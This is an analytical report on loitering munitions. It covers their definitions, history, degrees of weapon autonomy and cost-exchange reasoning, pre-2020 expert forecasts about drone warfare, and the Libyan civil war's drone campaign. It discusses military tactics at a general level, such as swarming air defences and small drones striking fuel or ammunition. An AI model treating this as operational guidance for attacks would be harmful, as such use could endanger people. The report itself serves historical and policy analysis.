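# Why defence analysts underestimated loitering munitions, and what that means for forecasts of military AI

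## What is a loitering munition, and what does a forecast about one claim?

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area, find a target and destroy itself by hitting it. Newspapers often call it a "kamikaze drone" or "suicide drone". Israeli engineers built the first commercially successful model around 1990 to attack radars, and armies have since bought versions that a single soldier can carry and launch. Before 2020, several leading defence analysts judged that drones would not decide wars between states. Libya's civil war, the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh and, above all, the war in Ukraine tested that judgement. The result matters beyond loitering munitions because governments now want similar judgements about weapons that rely on artificial intelligence.

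Part of the difficulty is that the word "drone" covers machines that differ enormously in price, range and purpose, so a forecast that holds for one may fail for another.

### The weapon and its neighbours

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, characterise loitering munitions as mobile, expendable, comparatively cheap weapons that can be built for use in large numbers. Operators may know at launch what sort of object the weapon will attack, such as a tank or a radar, but not where or when. An ordinary homing missile has far less time and space in which to search.

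The table sets the loitering munition beside four weapons that people often confuse with it.

| Weapon | Example | How it reaches a target | Fate of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition | Harop (Israel) | Circles for up to nine hours while an operator searches through its camera | Destroys itself |
| Cruise missile | Tomahawk (United States) | Flies fast to a target that planners normally choose before launch | Destroys itself |
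| Reusable armed drone | TB2 (Turkey) | Patrols for up to 27 hours and releases small guided weapons | Returns to base |
| One-way attack drone that does not loiter | Shahed-136 (Iran) | Flies slowly to fixed coordinates | Destroys itself |
| FPV ("first-person view") drone | Vyriy-10 (Ukraine) | A pilot steers it by live video, usually for minutes | Usually destroys itself |

A one-way attack drone is any drone that its users expect to lose in the attack. Most can orbit until an operator or an onboard sensor finds something to hit, according to Gettinger's short history of the weapon, *One way attack* (2023). Those that can are loitering munitions. The Shahed-136 in its basic form is a one-way attack drone but not a loitering munition.

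Loitering munitions are hardest to distinguish from cruise missiles. Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* places them in a "halfway house" between drones and cruise missiles. NATO defines a missile as any munition that flies under its own power and follows a guided course, and *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones?*, a primer from the specialist newsletter Missile Matters, points out that a Shahed fits this definition. The Shahed differs from a traditional cruise missile in degree. It has a simpler engine, cruder guidance and a smaller payload, which make it cheap enough to launch in large numbers. Russia has been narrowing these differences by fitting some versions with turbojets, target seekers and heavier payloads. The newsletter also classes Ukraine's Palianytsia and Peklo, which Ukrainian observers call "missile-drones", as simply small cruise missiles.

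The category has other unclear boundaries. Some manufacturers now offer loitering munitions that can return if they find no target. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a white paper in which one of them, Teledyne FLIR, called such models cheaper and more accurate than one-way types, though the company has an obvious interest in the comparison. An FPV drone can also hover and search for a few minutes, so a broad definition of loitering munitions would include it.

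These disputes affect how analysts count weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 at about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. If the Shahed is classed as a missile, Russia fired roughly 5,500 missiles and no drones. An analyst who counts only loitering munitions gets a figure near zero, unless some of the Shaheds had seekers and could search. Three analysts using these different definitions could draw three different lessons about drones from the same damage.

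Categories can also affect what gets built. In the 1970s the United States experimented with weapons on a remotely piloted aircraft called the BGM-34C. The 1979 SALT II arms treaty classed it as a cruise missile, so it counted towards the American limit on those weapons. In *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021) blame the programme's end on this classification and on technical over-ambition. The United States did not try to arm a drone again for two decades.

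### From radar hunter to infantry weapon

The idea of a flying machine that crashes into its target goes back to the Kettering Bug of the First World War. Loitering versions began as a way to attack air defences, the radars, guns and missiles a country uses to find and shoot down aircraft. In early 1973 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a project called AXILLARY to build cheap drones that would circle until an enemy radar switched on and then dive into it. The designers left out the remote pilot to make the drones cheaper and simpler. "We don't want a man in the loop," an Air Force general told Congress in 1975. Because of budget cuts and an increasingly complicated design, neither AXILLARY nor its successors produced a working weapon, but Gettinger thinks they probably contributed to the Harpy, which the Israeli company IAI developed in the late 1980s.

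The Harpy carries a radio receiver tuned to radar signals. IAI gives its endurance as nine hours, and its buyers include China, India, South Korea and Turkey. In the late 1990s the company began work on the Harop, which adds a daylight and infrared camera and a two-way link to a ground station. IAI publicly showed the Harop in 2009, and Azerbaijan flew it in combat as early as April 2016. The camera widened the choice of targets from radars to almost anything an operator could see. The Harop also brought a person back into the attack, so it is less autonomous than the older Harpy, and these weapons have not moved steadily from human to machine control.

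Smaller models followed. The American Switchblade, which emerged in the 2000s, was a loitering munition that special forces could carry, and the Polish Warmate and Turkish Kargu were aimed at a similar market. By 2017, companies were selling many of these weapons to infantry as a more precise alternative to the mortar. *Loitering Munitions In Focus*, a survey published that year by Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, identified roughly 35 types in use or development in eight countries.

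Six years later Gettinger, co-author of the Bard survey, counted again for the Vertical Flight Society's *VFS Publishes Study on One-Way Attack Drones* (2023). He found more than 210 types and 32 producing countries, over half of which had apparently entered the market since the first count. The second count includes historical models, about 13 percent of the list, so the two totals are not strictly comparable. Even without those models, the number of types had grown about fivefold.

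### How an attack proceeds

An attack with a loitering munition follows the same steps with every model. Someone launches the munition and sends it to an area, where it searches for targets. A person or a program identifies a possible target by sight or by its radio signals, and a person or a program then decides whether to strike. If the decision is to strike, the munition dives at the target. Models differ in which of these steps a person carries out and which are automated.

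According to IAI, the Harop flies itself to a holding area and circles. An operator then directs it towards the target area, studies the video, selects a target and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target and dives on it, but the operator can still call off the dive and try again. With the Harpy, people choose the area and the radar frequencies in advance, and the software then selects a radar and attacks it without further human input. If the radar goes silent during the dive, the Harpy can break off and resume circling.

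A range of arrangements lies between these two, and Bode and Watts describe it using a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the most controlled end, a person deliberates over each target, often by looking at it. With less human control, software lists targets and a person picks one, or software proposes a target and a person approves it. With less control still, software picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the far end, software compares what the sensors detect with a stored profile and attacks if they match. Outsiders can rarely tell which arrangement an army used on a given day, and Bode and Watts say they cannot verify when operators fly the Harpy or Harop in autonomous mode.

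Software can also take over a single step, which alone does not make a weapon autonomous. The usual example is terminal guidance, which steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target without the pilot's link or after the link fails. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, which is larger than the infantry model, could pursue a target that the operator had already selected, even after losing contact.

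The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon, in substance, as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The full wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that operators can override, so long as the weapon does not need their input. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. By that definition, the Harop is semi-autonomous when used as advertised. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) concluded that the Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon by the early 1990s.

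Barrie and colleagues, writing for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, use a much stricter definition. They require an autonomous weapon to carry out a mission in a complex environment, locate and categorise legitimate targets by itself, and be able to abort if the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. A Harpy does not qualify, because it matches radio signals and cannot weigh harm. Depending on the definition, a 2015 prediction that autonomous weapons would appear by 2025 was either very bold or a quarter of a century late, because such weapons already existed. The definition may change again. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, and CSIS has proposed extending the term to software that assigns targets to other weapons.

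### Getting through, and what it costs

A weapon that works on a test range still has to get past air defence and electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of the radio links, navigation signals and radars that weapons depend on. Electronic warfare affects each type differently. An FPV pilot who loses the video link usually loses the drone. A Shahed needs no pilot, but false navigation signals can send it off course. The Harpy depends on enemy radar transmissions, so a radar crew can defeat it by switching off, though the radar then can't detect aircraft.

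Analysts often judge such contests by cost exchange, which compares what the attacker spends with what the defender loses or spends. Bode and Watts put the price of a Switchblade 300 at around $50,000, though one estimate went as low as $6,000. They give about $140,000 for a Hellfire, a missile many American drones carry, and $32 million for some versions of the Reaper, a large reusable armed drone.

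Suppose an attacker launches ten $50,000 munitions at an air-defence vehicle worth $5 million. Jamming and gunfire stop nine, and the tenth destroys the vehicle. The attacker has spent $500,000 to inflict a loss ten times as large. If the defender instead fires a $140,000 interceptor at each munition and stops all ten, the vehicle survives, but the defender has spent $1.4 million to defeat $500,000 worth of weapons. The attacker breaks even when the share of munitions that hit equals the price of one munition divided by the value of the target, which here is one in a hundred. If better jamming pushed the hit rate below that, the attacker would on average spend more on munitions than the vehicle is worth.

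The calculation is useful but easy to misuse. At $6,000 a munition, the break-even rate in the same example falls to about one in 830, so the result depends heavily on an uncertain price. Hardware is also only part of the cost. CSIS estimates that a typical FPV strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. Attackers also combine weapons. RUSI, a British defence institute, describes Iran launching drones, loitering munitions and missiles together to overwhelm air defences. In such an attack, one weapon may hit in large part because the defender used interceptors on another.

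### Three claims about one weapon

A capability forecast is a claim that a weapon will exist and work by some date. An adoption forecast is about who will field it, in what numbers and how soon. An effect forecast is about what it will do to losses, tactics or the outcome of wars. In 2009 an analyst could have predicted that the Harop would reliably hit radars, that twenty armies would own it within a decade and that it would decide the next war in which it was used. The first prediction could have come true while the second failed because the Harop was too expensive and the third failed because the enemy jammed it. The third could also have come true without the second, since a single buyer could have used the Harop to decide a war.

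By 2017 there was little left to forecast about basic capability, since the Harpy had been on sale for a generation and the Bard survey was public. Adoption was harder to predict. In Gettinger's 2023 count, the United States and Israel accounted for nearly two-thirds of the one-way attack drones from before 2018, but only 12 percent of the models unveiled in the following five years. A forecaster who watched only the established suppliers would have missed most of the new models.

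Policy, as well as money, can keep armies from adopting a capability that already exists. The American company Anduril says its Altius drone can run an entire mission under a single supervisor, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike. A forecaster who correctly predicted that such a weapon would exist would, on this evidence, have been premature to predict that armies would let it choose its own targets.

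Forecasts of effect are the most vulnerable to error, because the effect depends on the enemy. The same munition may meet well-drilled crews with modern jammers or a few old missile launchers that cannot detect it. So the claim that drones will not decide wars between states could be true of the TB2 but not the FPV drone, or true against a country with dense air defences but not against one without them.

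## What did analysts expect before 2020?

Most of the forecasts come from a debate between 2014 and 2017 about whether armed drones would spread and make the world less stable. American drones had been firing missiles since November 2001, and many commentators feared what would happen when other states could do the same. Two groups of political scientists replied that the fear was exaggerated, and their claims about wars between states were part of that reply. They were thinking mainly of the drones in the news, the American Predator and its successor, the Reaper. Other writers in those years considered much cheaper machines and reached different conclusions.

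### Hard to build and harder to run

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (*Security Studies*, 2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli disputed the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. They argued that to make an advanced weapon, a country needs laboratories, test facilities and experience that it cannot easily borrow from other fields. They added that it also needs an organisation and infrastructure to use the weapon.

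Anderson (2014) quoted the working paper at length in *Readings* on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. In that version the Gillis split the problem into the platform (the aircraft), its components, and the "complement", the infrastructure that makes the aircraft useful. Even assuming that components were cheap and easy to buy, they thought most states would find it too hard to build and support the aircraft.

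The Gillis tested their argument on three kinds of drone: loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft. They found that the United States, Britain, Germany and France had all struggled to produce or adopt such drones. They reasoned that if rich countries with advanced defence industries had this much trouble, countries without those industries would hardly do better. Their argument rests mostly on this inference, which is strongest where the poorer country is trying to build the same machine to the same standard.

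The Gillis expected drones of various types to keep spreading, but thought "only the most advanced and wealthiest countries" would field combat-effective ones that could shift the global balance of power. The working paper qualified this forecast with "at least in the short term". The Gillis also allowed that a breakthrough might make drones cheaper and easier to build, though they thought the history of warfare gave grounds for scepticism.

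The Harpy is the only loitering munition named in the quoted passages, where it serves as an example of diplomatic pressure. Israel had agreed to upgrade Harpys for China but backed out under pressure from the United States. The Gillis concluded that Washington could restrain such sales through economic and military pressure, without a new treaty.

In May 2016 the Gillis made their case to general readers in The Diplomat, a magazine about Asian affairs. Worried commentators often pointed out that more than 80 countries owned drones. The Gillis replied that most of those countries owned poor ones, and that counting drones without their support was like counting trains without considering how much railway a country had. They added that even advanced drones were vulnerable to rifle fire and off-the-shelf software.

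They were equally unimpressed by the drone strikes that other countries had carried out. Iraq's first strike had killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters, and only the United States, Britain and Russia had launched drone strikes outside their own borders. They concluded that drone wars between states were not viable then or in the near future.

The analysts' reasons were technical. A state without communications satellites could not fly drones much beyond 100 kilometres. Simple anti-aircraft guns such as the Soviet-designed ZU-23-2 had spread all over the world, so drones would survive only if the enemy had no air defences or the attacker had already won control of the air. Few states outside NATO could win that control.

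The Gillis also doubted that rivals were catching up with the United States. France had spent about 15 years on failed attempts to build long-range surveillance drones before it decided to buy the Reaper in 2013. Russia's drones could hit only stationary targets. Turkey was trying to buy Reapers because it had not yet built an equivalent of the Predator, by then a 20-year-old design. The Gillis distrusted Iranian claims because Iran had a long history of displaying fake weapons. They thought mortars and car bombs were far more cost-effective for terrorists than drones. The essay does not mention loitering munitions, and it uses the Predator and the Reaper as the standard for what a serious drone can do.

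Anderson, a law professor, found the working paper most persuasive on the difficulty of keeping drones in the air and running a satellite network for them. He thought its assumptions about the drone industry and the direction of the technology were more open to dispute. He also pointed out that a network may be hard to build but still easy to attack, and he expected this vulnerability to push armies towards automating parts of it.

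### Easy to shoot down

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann focused more on what drones could do than on who could build them. They considered six settings: counterterrorism, war between states, the outbreak and deterrence of crises, coercive diplomacy, repression at home, and terrorism by armed groups. They expected drones to matter a good deal in some of these and little in others.

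*Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (December 2016) argued that drones worked well against militants in places such as Gaza, Yemen and the tribal areas of Pakistan partly because those places lacked sophisticated air defences. Against a state with such defences, a low, slow aircraft would not survive long. Drones also had limited range, speed and lethality and, like other aircraft, could not take and hold territory.

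The forecast for coercive diplomacy followed from the same weakness. A threat works only if the state making it can carry it out, so drones that cannot get past air defences are of little use for coercion. But the three authors thought surveillance drones might calm border disputes, because each side could see an attack coming. They expected some of the largest consequences inside authoritarian states, because a ruler who relied on drones would need to persuade far fewer soldiers to fire on their fellow citizens.

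The forecast about war between states was stronger in some versions than in others. According to the working paper's abstract, which Anderson (2016) reproduced in *Military Drones*, drones were "unlikely to have a large impact on interstate warfare". The essay forecast "minimal impact on interstate relations". The journal article's summary makes the narrower claim that drones "will not play a decisive role in interstate conflicts" and will rarely be "winning weapons". A weapon can have a large impact on a war without deciding it, so a war could disprove the working paper's version without disproving the summary's.

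Horowitz and colleagues also limited their claims to "current-generation" drones. They named three developments that could bring drones into the mainstream of war between states: swarms of small drones that could overwhelm air defences, stealth that could hide drones from radar, and greater speed that could make them harder to hit. The Pentagon was already testing a swarm of Perdix mini-drones launched from fighter jets. Horowitz and colleagues gave no dates, but they expected the real impact in the "mid- to long-term, rather than the near-term". They also warned that analysts preoccupied with future drones tended to exaggerate what existing ones could do.

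Neither the summary nor the essay mentions loitering munitions, including the Harpy and Harop, which IAI had designed to attack air defences. The essay discusses one-way attack drones only as weapons for armed groups. It argues that a small drone carrying explosives could serve militants as a precision weapon and replace some suicide bombers where recruits were scarce. It cites an October 2016 attack in which an inexpensive-looking drone sent by the Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers. It does not discuss what a regular army might do with thousands of such drones.

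The two sceptical groups supported each other's work. The Gillis cited the forthcoming article by Horowitz and colleagues as further evidence for their prediction. Some disagreed, and Boyle, Horowitz and colleagues (2018) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published Horowitz and colleagues' article.

### Small, smart and many

T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the National Defense University in Washington who had served 30 years in the US Marine Corps, began with the price of American weapons. *The Future of Warfare* (Hammes, 2014) described a military that was buying fewer machines as they became more advanced. The US Air Force had planned to buy 750 F-22 fighters and stopped at 187. The US Navy had planned 32 Zumwalt destroyers and was building three. Meanwhile, small drones were becoming cheaper and more capable every year, largely because of civilian demand.

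Hammes took his examples from hobbyists and farmers as well as armies. In 2003 an amateur flew a GPS-guided model plane made of balsa and plywood from Newfoundland to Ireland on less than a gallon of fuel. The plane was cheap enough for him to build 23, and the third one made the crossing. Farmers were buying drones that took off, surveyed a vineyard and landed without a pilot. Hammes wrote that such machines lacked only a payload to be precision weapons.

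Loitering munitions were central to Hammes's case. China had mounted 18 Harpys on a single truck, and its version could fly 500 kilometres with a 32-kilogram warhead. Hammes called this "a first step toward inexpensive swarms", but acknowledged that a Harpy was still expensive and that only a well-funded state could deploy many of them. He expected the next step to come from commercial parts. Within the decade, he said, American forces should expect attacks by cheap air, sea and ground drones every time they deployed to fight. He thought armed groups and less scrupulous states would probably be the first to let such weapons find their own targets, because Western armies had higher standards for telling targets apart.

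Two longer pieces by Hammes (2016) extended the argument. *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dealt with strategy, while *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance* addressed a military readership in the journal Joint Force Quarterly. In both, he relied on a set of prices. An American guided artillery shell, the Excalibur, cost about $100,000, and a new fuze that turned an ordinary shell into a precision weapon cost about $10,000. A commercial drone cost much less than the fuze, flew further than a shell and did not need artillery's large supply and training organisation. Researchers at the University of Virginia had printed a drone in a day and guided it with an Android phone, for a total of $2,500.

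He then estimated what a small factory could produce. If 3D printing became a hundred times faster, as one developer said it could, a printer that made one drone a day would make 100, and a factory with 100 printers could make 10,000 a day. Assembly and shipping would become the bottleneck, followed by preparing thousands of drones for launch. He cited the Chinese truck as evidence that an army could manage the launching, and calculated that a vehicle of similar size could carry more than 100 drones the size of the Switchblade.

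Some of Hammes's comparisons depend heavily on his assumptions. In 2014 he estimated that the price of one new American bomber would buy 4,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles. This fits a sceptic's estimate of about $2 billion for the bomber and a price of $470,000 for the Tomahawk, which assumes that 3D printing would make it 40 percent cheaper. Hammes also gave the Air Force's projection of $550 million for the bomber and the Pentagon's 2012 budget figure of $1.1 million for a newer Tomahawk. At those prices, the money for one bomber would buy 500 missiles.

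Hammes described two ways a small drone could be effective despite carrying little explosive. The first was to arm it with an explosively formed penetrator, a charge that shapes a copper plate into a projectile. Insurgents in Iraq had used these against armoured vehicles, and some were small enough to fit on a small drone. The second, which he called "bringing the detonator", was to attack targets that already contain flammable or explosive material, such as fuel trucks, ammunition dumps and parked aircraft. A few ounces of explosive in the right place would be enough to set them off.

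He thought remote-controlled drones would most likely come first, and noted that hobbyists were already flying fast FPV drones with video goggles. He expected autonomous drones to follow and to be harder to stop, because jamming doesn't work on a drone that needs no radio link or GPS. He thought the software already existed for many kinds of autonomous flight, and cited a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called autonomous weapons feasible within years.

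He expected drones to strengthen the defender. Between 1863 and 1917, rifles, machine guns and artillery had made it deadly to move above ground, which led to trench warfare. Swarms of drones might have the same effect on movement on land, at sea and in the air. The quantity of weapons would matter again, after decades in which the United States had relied on precision. Enemies would be able to hit bases, ports and perhaps the American homeland. Countries might also be able to switch civilian factories to war production again, as they had in the Second World War, since a 3D printer can make whatever its software specifies.

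Hammes was careful about timing. He compared expensive modern weapons to the battleships of the 1920s and 1930s, which navies kept improving while aircraft carriers overtook them. That change took nearly 20 years, and he thought navies had been right to spend on battleships early on but had missed the moment when carriers became the better weapon. In 2014 he wrote that nobody could predict the future with certainty and recommended hedging, for example by buying 600 or 700 F-35 fighters instead of 2,400 and adding large numbers of cheap drones. In 2016 he called for rigorous experiments on whether the defence had the advantage. He also wanted the Pentagon to test jammers and directed-energy weapons against an opponent who adapted to them.

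Hammes and the Gillis were partly writing about different weapons. A Reaper needs an air base and a satellite link, while a truck of Harpys needs a crew of one or two. But they also disagreed about small drones. The Gillis thought platforms with limited endurance, sensors and computing power had little relevance to international stability, and they expected cheap countermeasures to defeat even more capable ones. Hammes thought low cost and large numbers would make up for those weaknesses and that autonomy would remove some of them. He disagreed with Horowitz and colleagues more about timing. They treated swarms as a possibility for the next generation of drones, whereas he thought the Harpy truck showed that an army could launch a swarm with 1990s technology.

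### Different answers for different drones

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a series of reports on drones in these years with elements of both views. Sayler (2015), in *A World of Proliferated Drones*, sorted drones into four classes by how easily a buyer could get them and how much infrastructure they needed: hobbyist drones, midsize military and commercial drones, large military drones such as the Reaper, and stealth combat drones, which only the United States was known to operate.

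Sayler's forecasts differ by class of drone. She expected large drones without stealth or electronic warfare equipment to remain vulnerable to advanced air defences and fighter aircraft, as did Horowitz and colleagues. Hobbyist drones could carry a few kilograms for a few kilometres and stay up for about 15 minutes, and jamming or rifle fire could stop them. But she thought they would eventually fly without GPS and could then make massed attacks. Simple armed drones, used in large numbers, could let a state, a group or even an individual overpower a much stronger opponent.

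She expected armies to arm more of their midsize drones, at first by packing them with explosives for one-way attacks. Hezbollah had already tried this in the 2006 Lebanon war, when it sent drones carrying a total of 27 kilograms of explosives and projectiles towards cities, but the Israelis shot them down. In 2015 Ukraine's army was flying modified hobbyist drones against Russian-backed rebels.

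Sayler was also more optimistic than the Gillis about flying drones without satellites. She put the range of a direct radio link at 200 to 300 kilometres and calculated that using a second drone as a relay could extend this to as much as 800. The Gillis also considered relays, but thought existing drones were too vulnerable for this.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017), written to advise the new Trump administration, made the central forecast that drones would keep spreading whatever the United States did. At least 16 countries had armed drones by then, 20 more were seeking to develop them, and China had supplied almost all the armed drones bought abroad. CNAS considered it inevitable that more states would use drones to strike beyond their borders. It attributed the spread to software, which costs almost nothing to copy. A DJI Mavic, a folding quadcopter that cost less than $1,000, could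 take off, follow a moving object and avoid obstacles by itself, so it flew more autonomously than a Reaper.

CNAS agreed with the Gillis, whose article it cited, that large military drones needed bases and doctrine and would therefore spread more slowly than commercial ones. The data on who owned armed drones came from Fuhrmann and Horowitz, who had also shared their figures with Sayler. The sceptics and CNAS, whose position was between theirs and Hammes's, were therefore working from much of the same information.

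In its 2017 report, CNAS treated one-way attack drones as a tool of armed groups. Houthi rebels in Yemen had used Iranian-supplied ones against Patriot air-defence batteries, and the Islamic State had launched a wave of attacks on Iraqi troops with small armed drones. CNAS thought such attacks could cause significant problems for American ground troops, who had not faced enemy air attack for decades. But its recommendations concerned reusable drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 states to limit missile exports, covered drones as if they were missiles. CNAS called this "hopelessly outdated", because most drones in 1987, when the regime began, were one-way targets for gunnery practice, while modern drones were more like aircraft.

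### What governments bet on

These authors all wrote in English for mostly American readers. Evidence of what the governments of Israel, Turkey, Iran and China expected comes mainly from what they built and bought. This is weaker evidence than a written forecast, because those choices also depended on money, industry and what allies were willing to sell.

*Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a retrospective from the Israeli security institute INSS, describes how the United States and Germany, two of the pioneers, gave up on loitering munitions early, while two others, Israel and Iran, went on to build the Harpy and the Ababil. INSS credits Israel and Iran with recognising the weapon's potential. But INSS already knew how the weapon had turned out, so its judgement is weak evidence of how confident Israeli or Iranian planners were at the time.

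Britain's defence ministry began assessing loitering munitions in 2005, according to Think Defence's *Fire Shadow Loitering Munition*. Several companies competed for the work, including Thales and Rheinmetall, which offered a drone that could loiter for four hours and fly up to 200 kilometres. The programme led to Fire Shadow, a missile that could stay in the air for six hours, but the ministry eventually wrote the project off at a cost of about £95 million, according to Forces News' *Loitering Munitions*. Israel was by then exporting the Harop, and one that Azerbaijan launched in 2016 reportedly killed seven Armenian volunteers on a bus.

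Turkey hedged by operating Harpys and seeking American Reapers while developing its own armed drones. CNAS counted it among the 16 countries that had armed drones in 2017. In eastern Ukraine, Russia used drones mainly to find targets for its artillery. China advertised its own version of the Harpy for export.

American officials were divided. Anderson judged in 2016 that the idea of drones as a revolutionary weapon had "long since evaporated" within the US military, which had more experience with them than anyone. He meant the drones it was then flying. Meanwhile, the Air Force and Navy were funding research on swarms. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Pentagon had also named small explosive drones as a major battlefield threat for which it was not immediately prepared. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, predicted in December 2015 that authoritarian governments would "naturally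 gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they did not trust their own people.

By the end of the period, catalogues listed loitering munitions as an ordinary type of weapon. The Center for the Study of the Drone had called them an emerging field in early 2017. In January 2020 the National Defense University's publisher released a survey of drones compiled between February and August 2019 (NDU Press, 2020). It listed small tactical drones as the most common type available, followed by larger rotor-driven ones and loitering munitions.

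### The forecasts side by side

The table classifies each main claim as a forecast of capability, adoption or effect. Only Hammes in 2014 and Sayler set a time limit in years.

| Author | Claim | Kind of forecast | Weapon meant | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilli and Gilli, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* | Only the richest and most advanced states will field combat-effective drones that can shift the balance of power | Adoption, with an effect inferred from it | Loitering munitions, surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft | Working paper 2014, article January 2016 |
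| Gilli and Gilli, The Diplomat | Wars between states fought with drones are not viable now or in the near future | Effect | Chiefly reusable armed drones such as the Reaper | May 2016 |
| Horowitz and colleagues | Drones will not be decisive between states, because air defences can shoot them down | Effect | "Current-generation" drones | Autumn 2016 |
| Horowitz and colleagues | Armed groups are likely to find small explosive drones useful as precision weapons | Adoption | Small one-way attack drones | December 2016 |
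| Horowitz and colleagues | Swarms, stealth and speed could make drones matter between states in the medium to long term | Capability and effect | Next-generation drones | December 2016 |
| Hammes | Within the decade, US forces should expect attacks by cheap drones on every combat deployment | Adoption | Cheap air, sea and ground drones, with the Harpy as a first step | July 2014 |
| Hammes | Many cheap, smart weapons may overwhelm a few complex ones and favour the defender | Effect | Small drones, increasingly autonomous, including loitering munitions | January 2016 |
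| Hammes | Remotely controlled attack drones will most likely appear before autonomous ones | Capability | Small drones, including ones flown with video goggles | Spring 2016 |
| Sayler | Simple armed drones in large numbers could overpower a much stronger opponent | Effect | Hobbyist and midsize drones, including one-way types | June 2015 |
| Sayler | More countries will own armed drones in the next 5 to 10 years | Adoption | Large military drones | June 2015 |
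| CNAS | Drones will keep spreading whatever the United States does, and more states will use them to strike abroad | Adoption | Chiefly reusable armed drones | June 2017 |

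## What did drones and loitering munitions do in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh?

Two wars tested the forecasts within four years of the main articles. In Libya's civil war, both sides flew large armed drones supplied by foreign governments. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used both reusable armed drones and loitering munitions against Armenian forces. The Turkish TB2 drone flew in both wars. It did badly in some months and very well in others, so analysts have cited it to support opposite conclusions.

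### Libya: the TB2 fails, then succeeds

In April 2019 General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army (LNA), which held the east of the country, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). Turkey backed the GNA, while Russia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates backed Haftar. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) and *Beware the Hype* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, 2021) reconstructed the air campaign from press reports, think-tank papers and a public database of drone crashes.

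Emirati pilots flew Chinese Wing Loong drones for the LNA, and Turkish crews flew Turkish TB2s and Anka-S drones for the GNA. Observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes between April and November 2019, and the UN envoy, Ghassan Salamé, called the conflict "the largest drone war in the world". The large drones were reusable. Loitering munitions played a small role, apart from a disputed episode in 2020 involving the Turkish Kargu-2.

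For most of 2019 the GNA's drones achieved little. Turkey delivered twelve TB2s between May and July, but the Emirates had given the LNA the Pantsir S-1, a Russian air-defence vehicle armed with guns and short-range missiles. Within a few months the LNA had destroyed most of the new drones in the air or on runways. For air defence, the GNA had only anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles, which brought down some Wing Loong drones but could not stop the LNA's air campaign.

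From November, Turkey supplemented its drones with two batteries of HAWK anti-aircraft missiles at the airports of Misrata and Mitiga, an electronic warfare system called KORAL, and frigates stationed offshore to detect aircraft. The missiles shot down LNA drones while KORAL jammed the LNA's radars, and the TB2s resumed their strikes. Turkey also brought in Syrian fighters, whose number grew from about 1,000 in January 2020 to about 15,000 that summer. GNA troops went on the offensive in March and drove the LNA out of the Tripoli area by June.

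Nobody knows how many Pantsirs the LNA lost. Calcara and colleagues cite media reports of at least 20 but label them unconfirmed. Borchert and colleagues cite a press count of about 23 for Libya and Syria together. They also list reasons why such a total is weak evidence of how a working Pantsir would do against a TB2. The Pantsir was designed to protect larger missile batteries, with help from long-range radars that the LNA did not have. Turkish crews appear to have attacked with five or six drones at a time, probably too many for one vehicle to track. Drones hit some Pantsirs while they were in hangars or on transporters. In May 2020 the surviving crews switched off their radars and searched with cameras, which Turkish jammers could not detect or blind. They then shot down several drones, but too late to affect the campaign.

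Both sides also lost many drones. Calcara and colleagues estimate that the GNA lost 22 of its 24 drones and the LNA between a third and a half of its fleet. Borchert and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the same crash database, found at least 29 losses, including 17 or 18 TB2s and 11 Wing Loongs. Calcara and colleagues treat these losses as evidence that drones give an attacker no advantage against capable air defences.

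The dates weaken this argument. By Calcara and colleagues' own figures, the GNA lost up to six TB2s in 2019, when it was mostly on the defensive, and sixteen in the first half of 2020, when it was winning. Losing two-thirds of a fleet in six months would probably have ended a manned air campaign. But TB2s could be worth using despite such losses, because no pilots died in them and the factory could have replaced the sixteen in roughly two months, at the production rate of about 90 a year that Borchert and colleagues cite.

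Calcara and colleagues attribute the end of the siege to Turkey's intervention and the LNA's lack of comparable foreign help, and they repeat the verdict that drones were "useful, but not decisive". That phrase comes from the title of an article that the International Institute for Strategic Studies published in November 2019, seven months before the siege ended, so it was written without knowledge of the outcome. Comparing the two phases gives stronger evidence. TB2s alone did not save the GNA in 2019, but they helped it win in 2020 when combined with jammers, air defence and thousands of extra infantry. Since these additions all arrived within a few months, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

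Foreigners built, supplied and flew every large drone in the Libyan campaign. This fits the Gillis' 2016 argument that drones need an infrastructure most states lack. But Turkey could provide that infrastructure along with the aircraft, as it next did for Azerbaijan. Borchert and colleagues call this arrangement "War as a Service".

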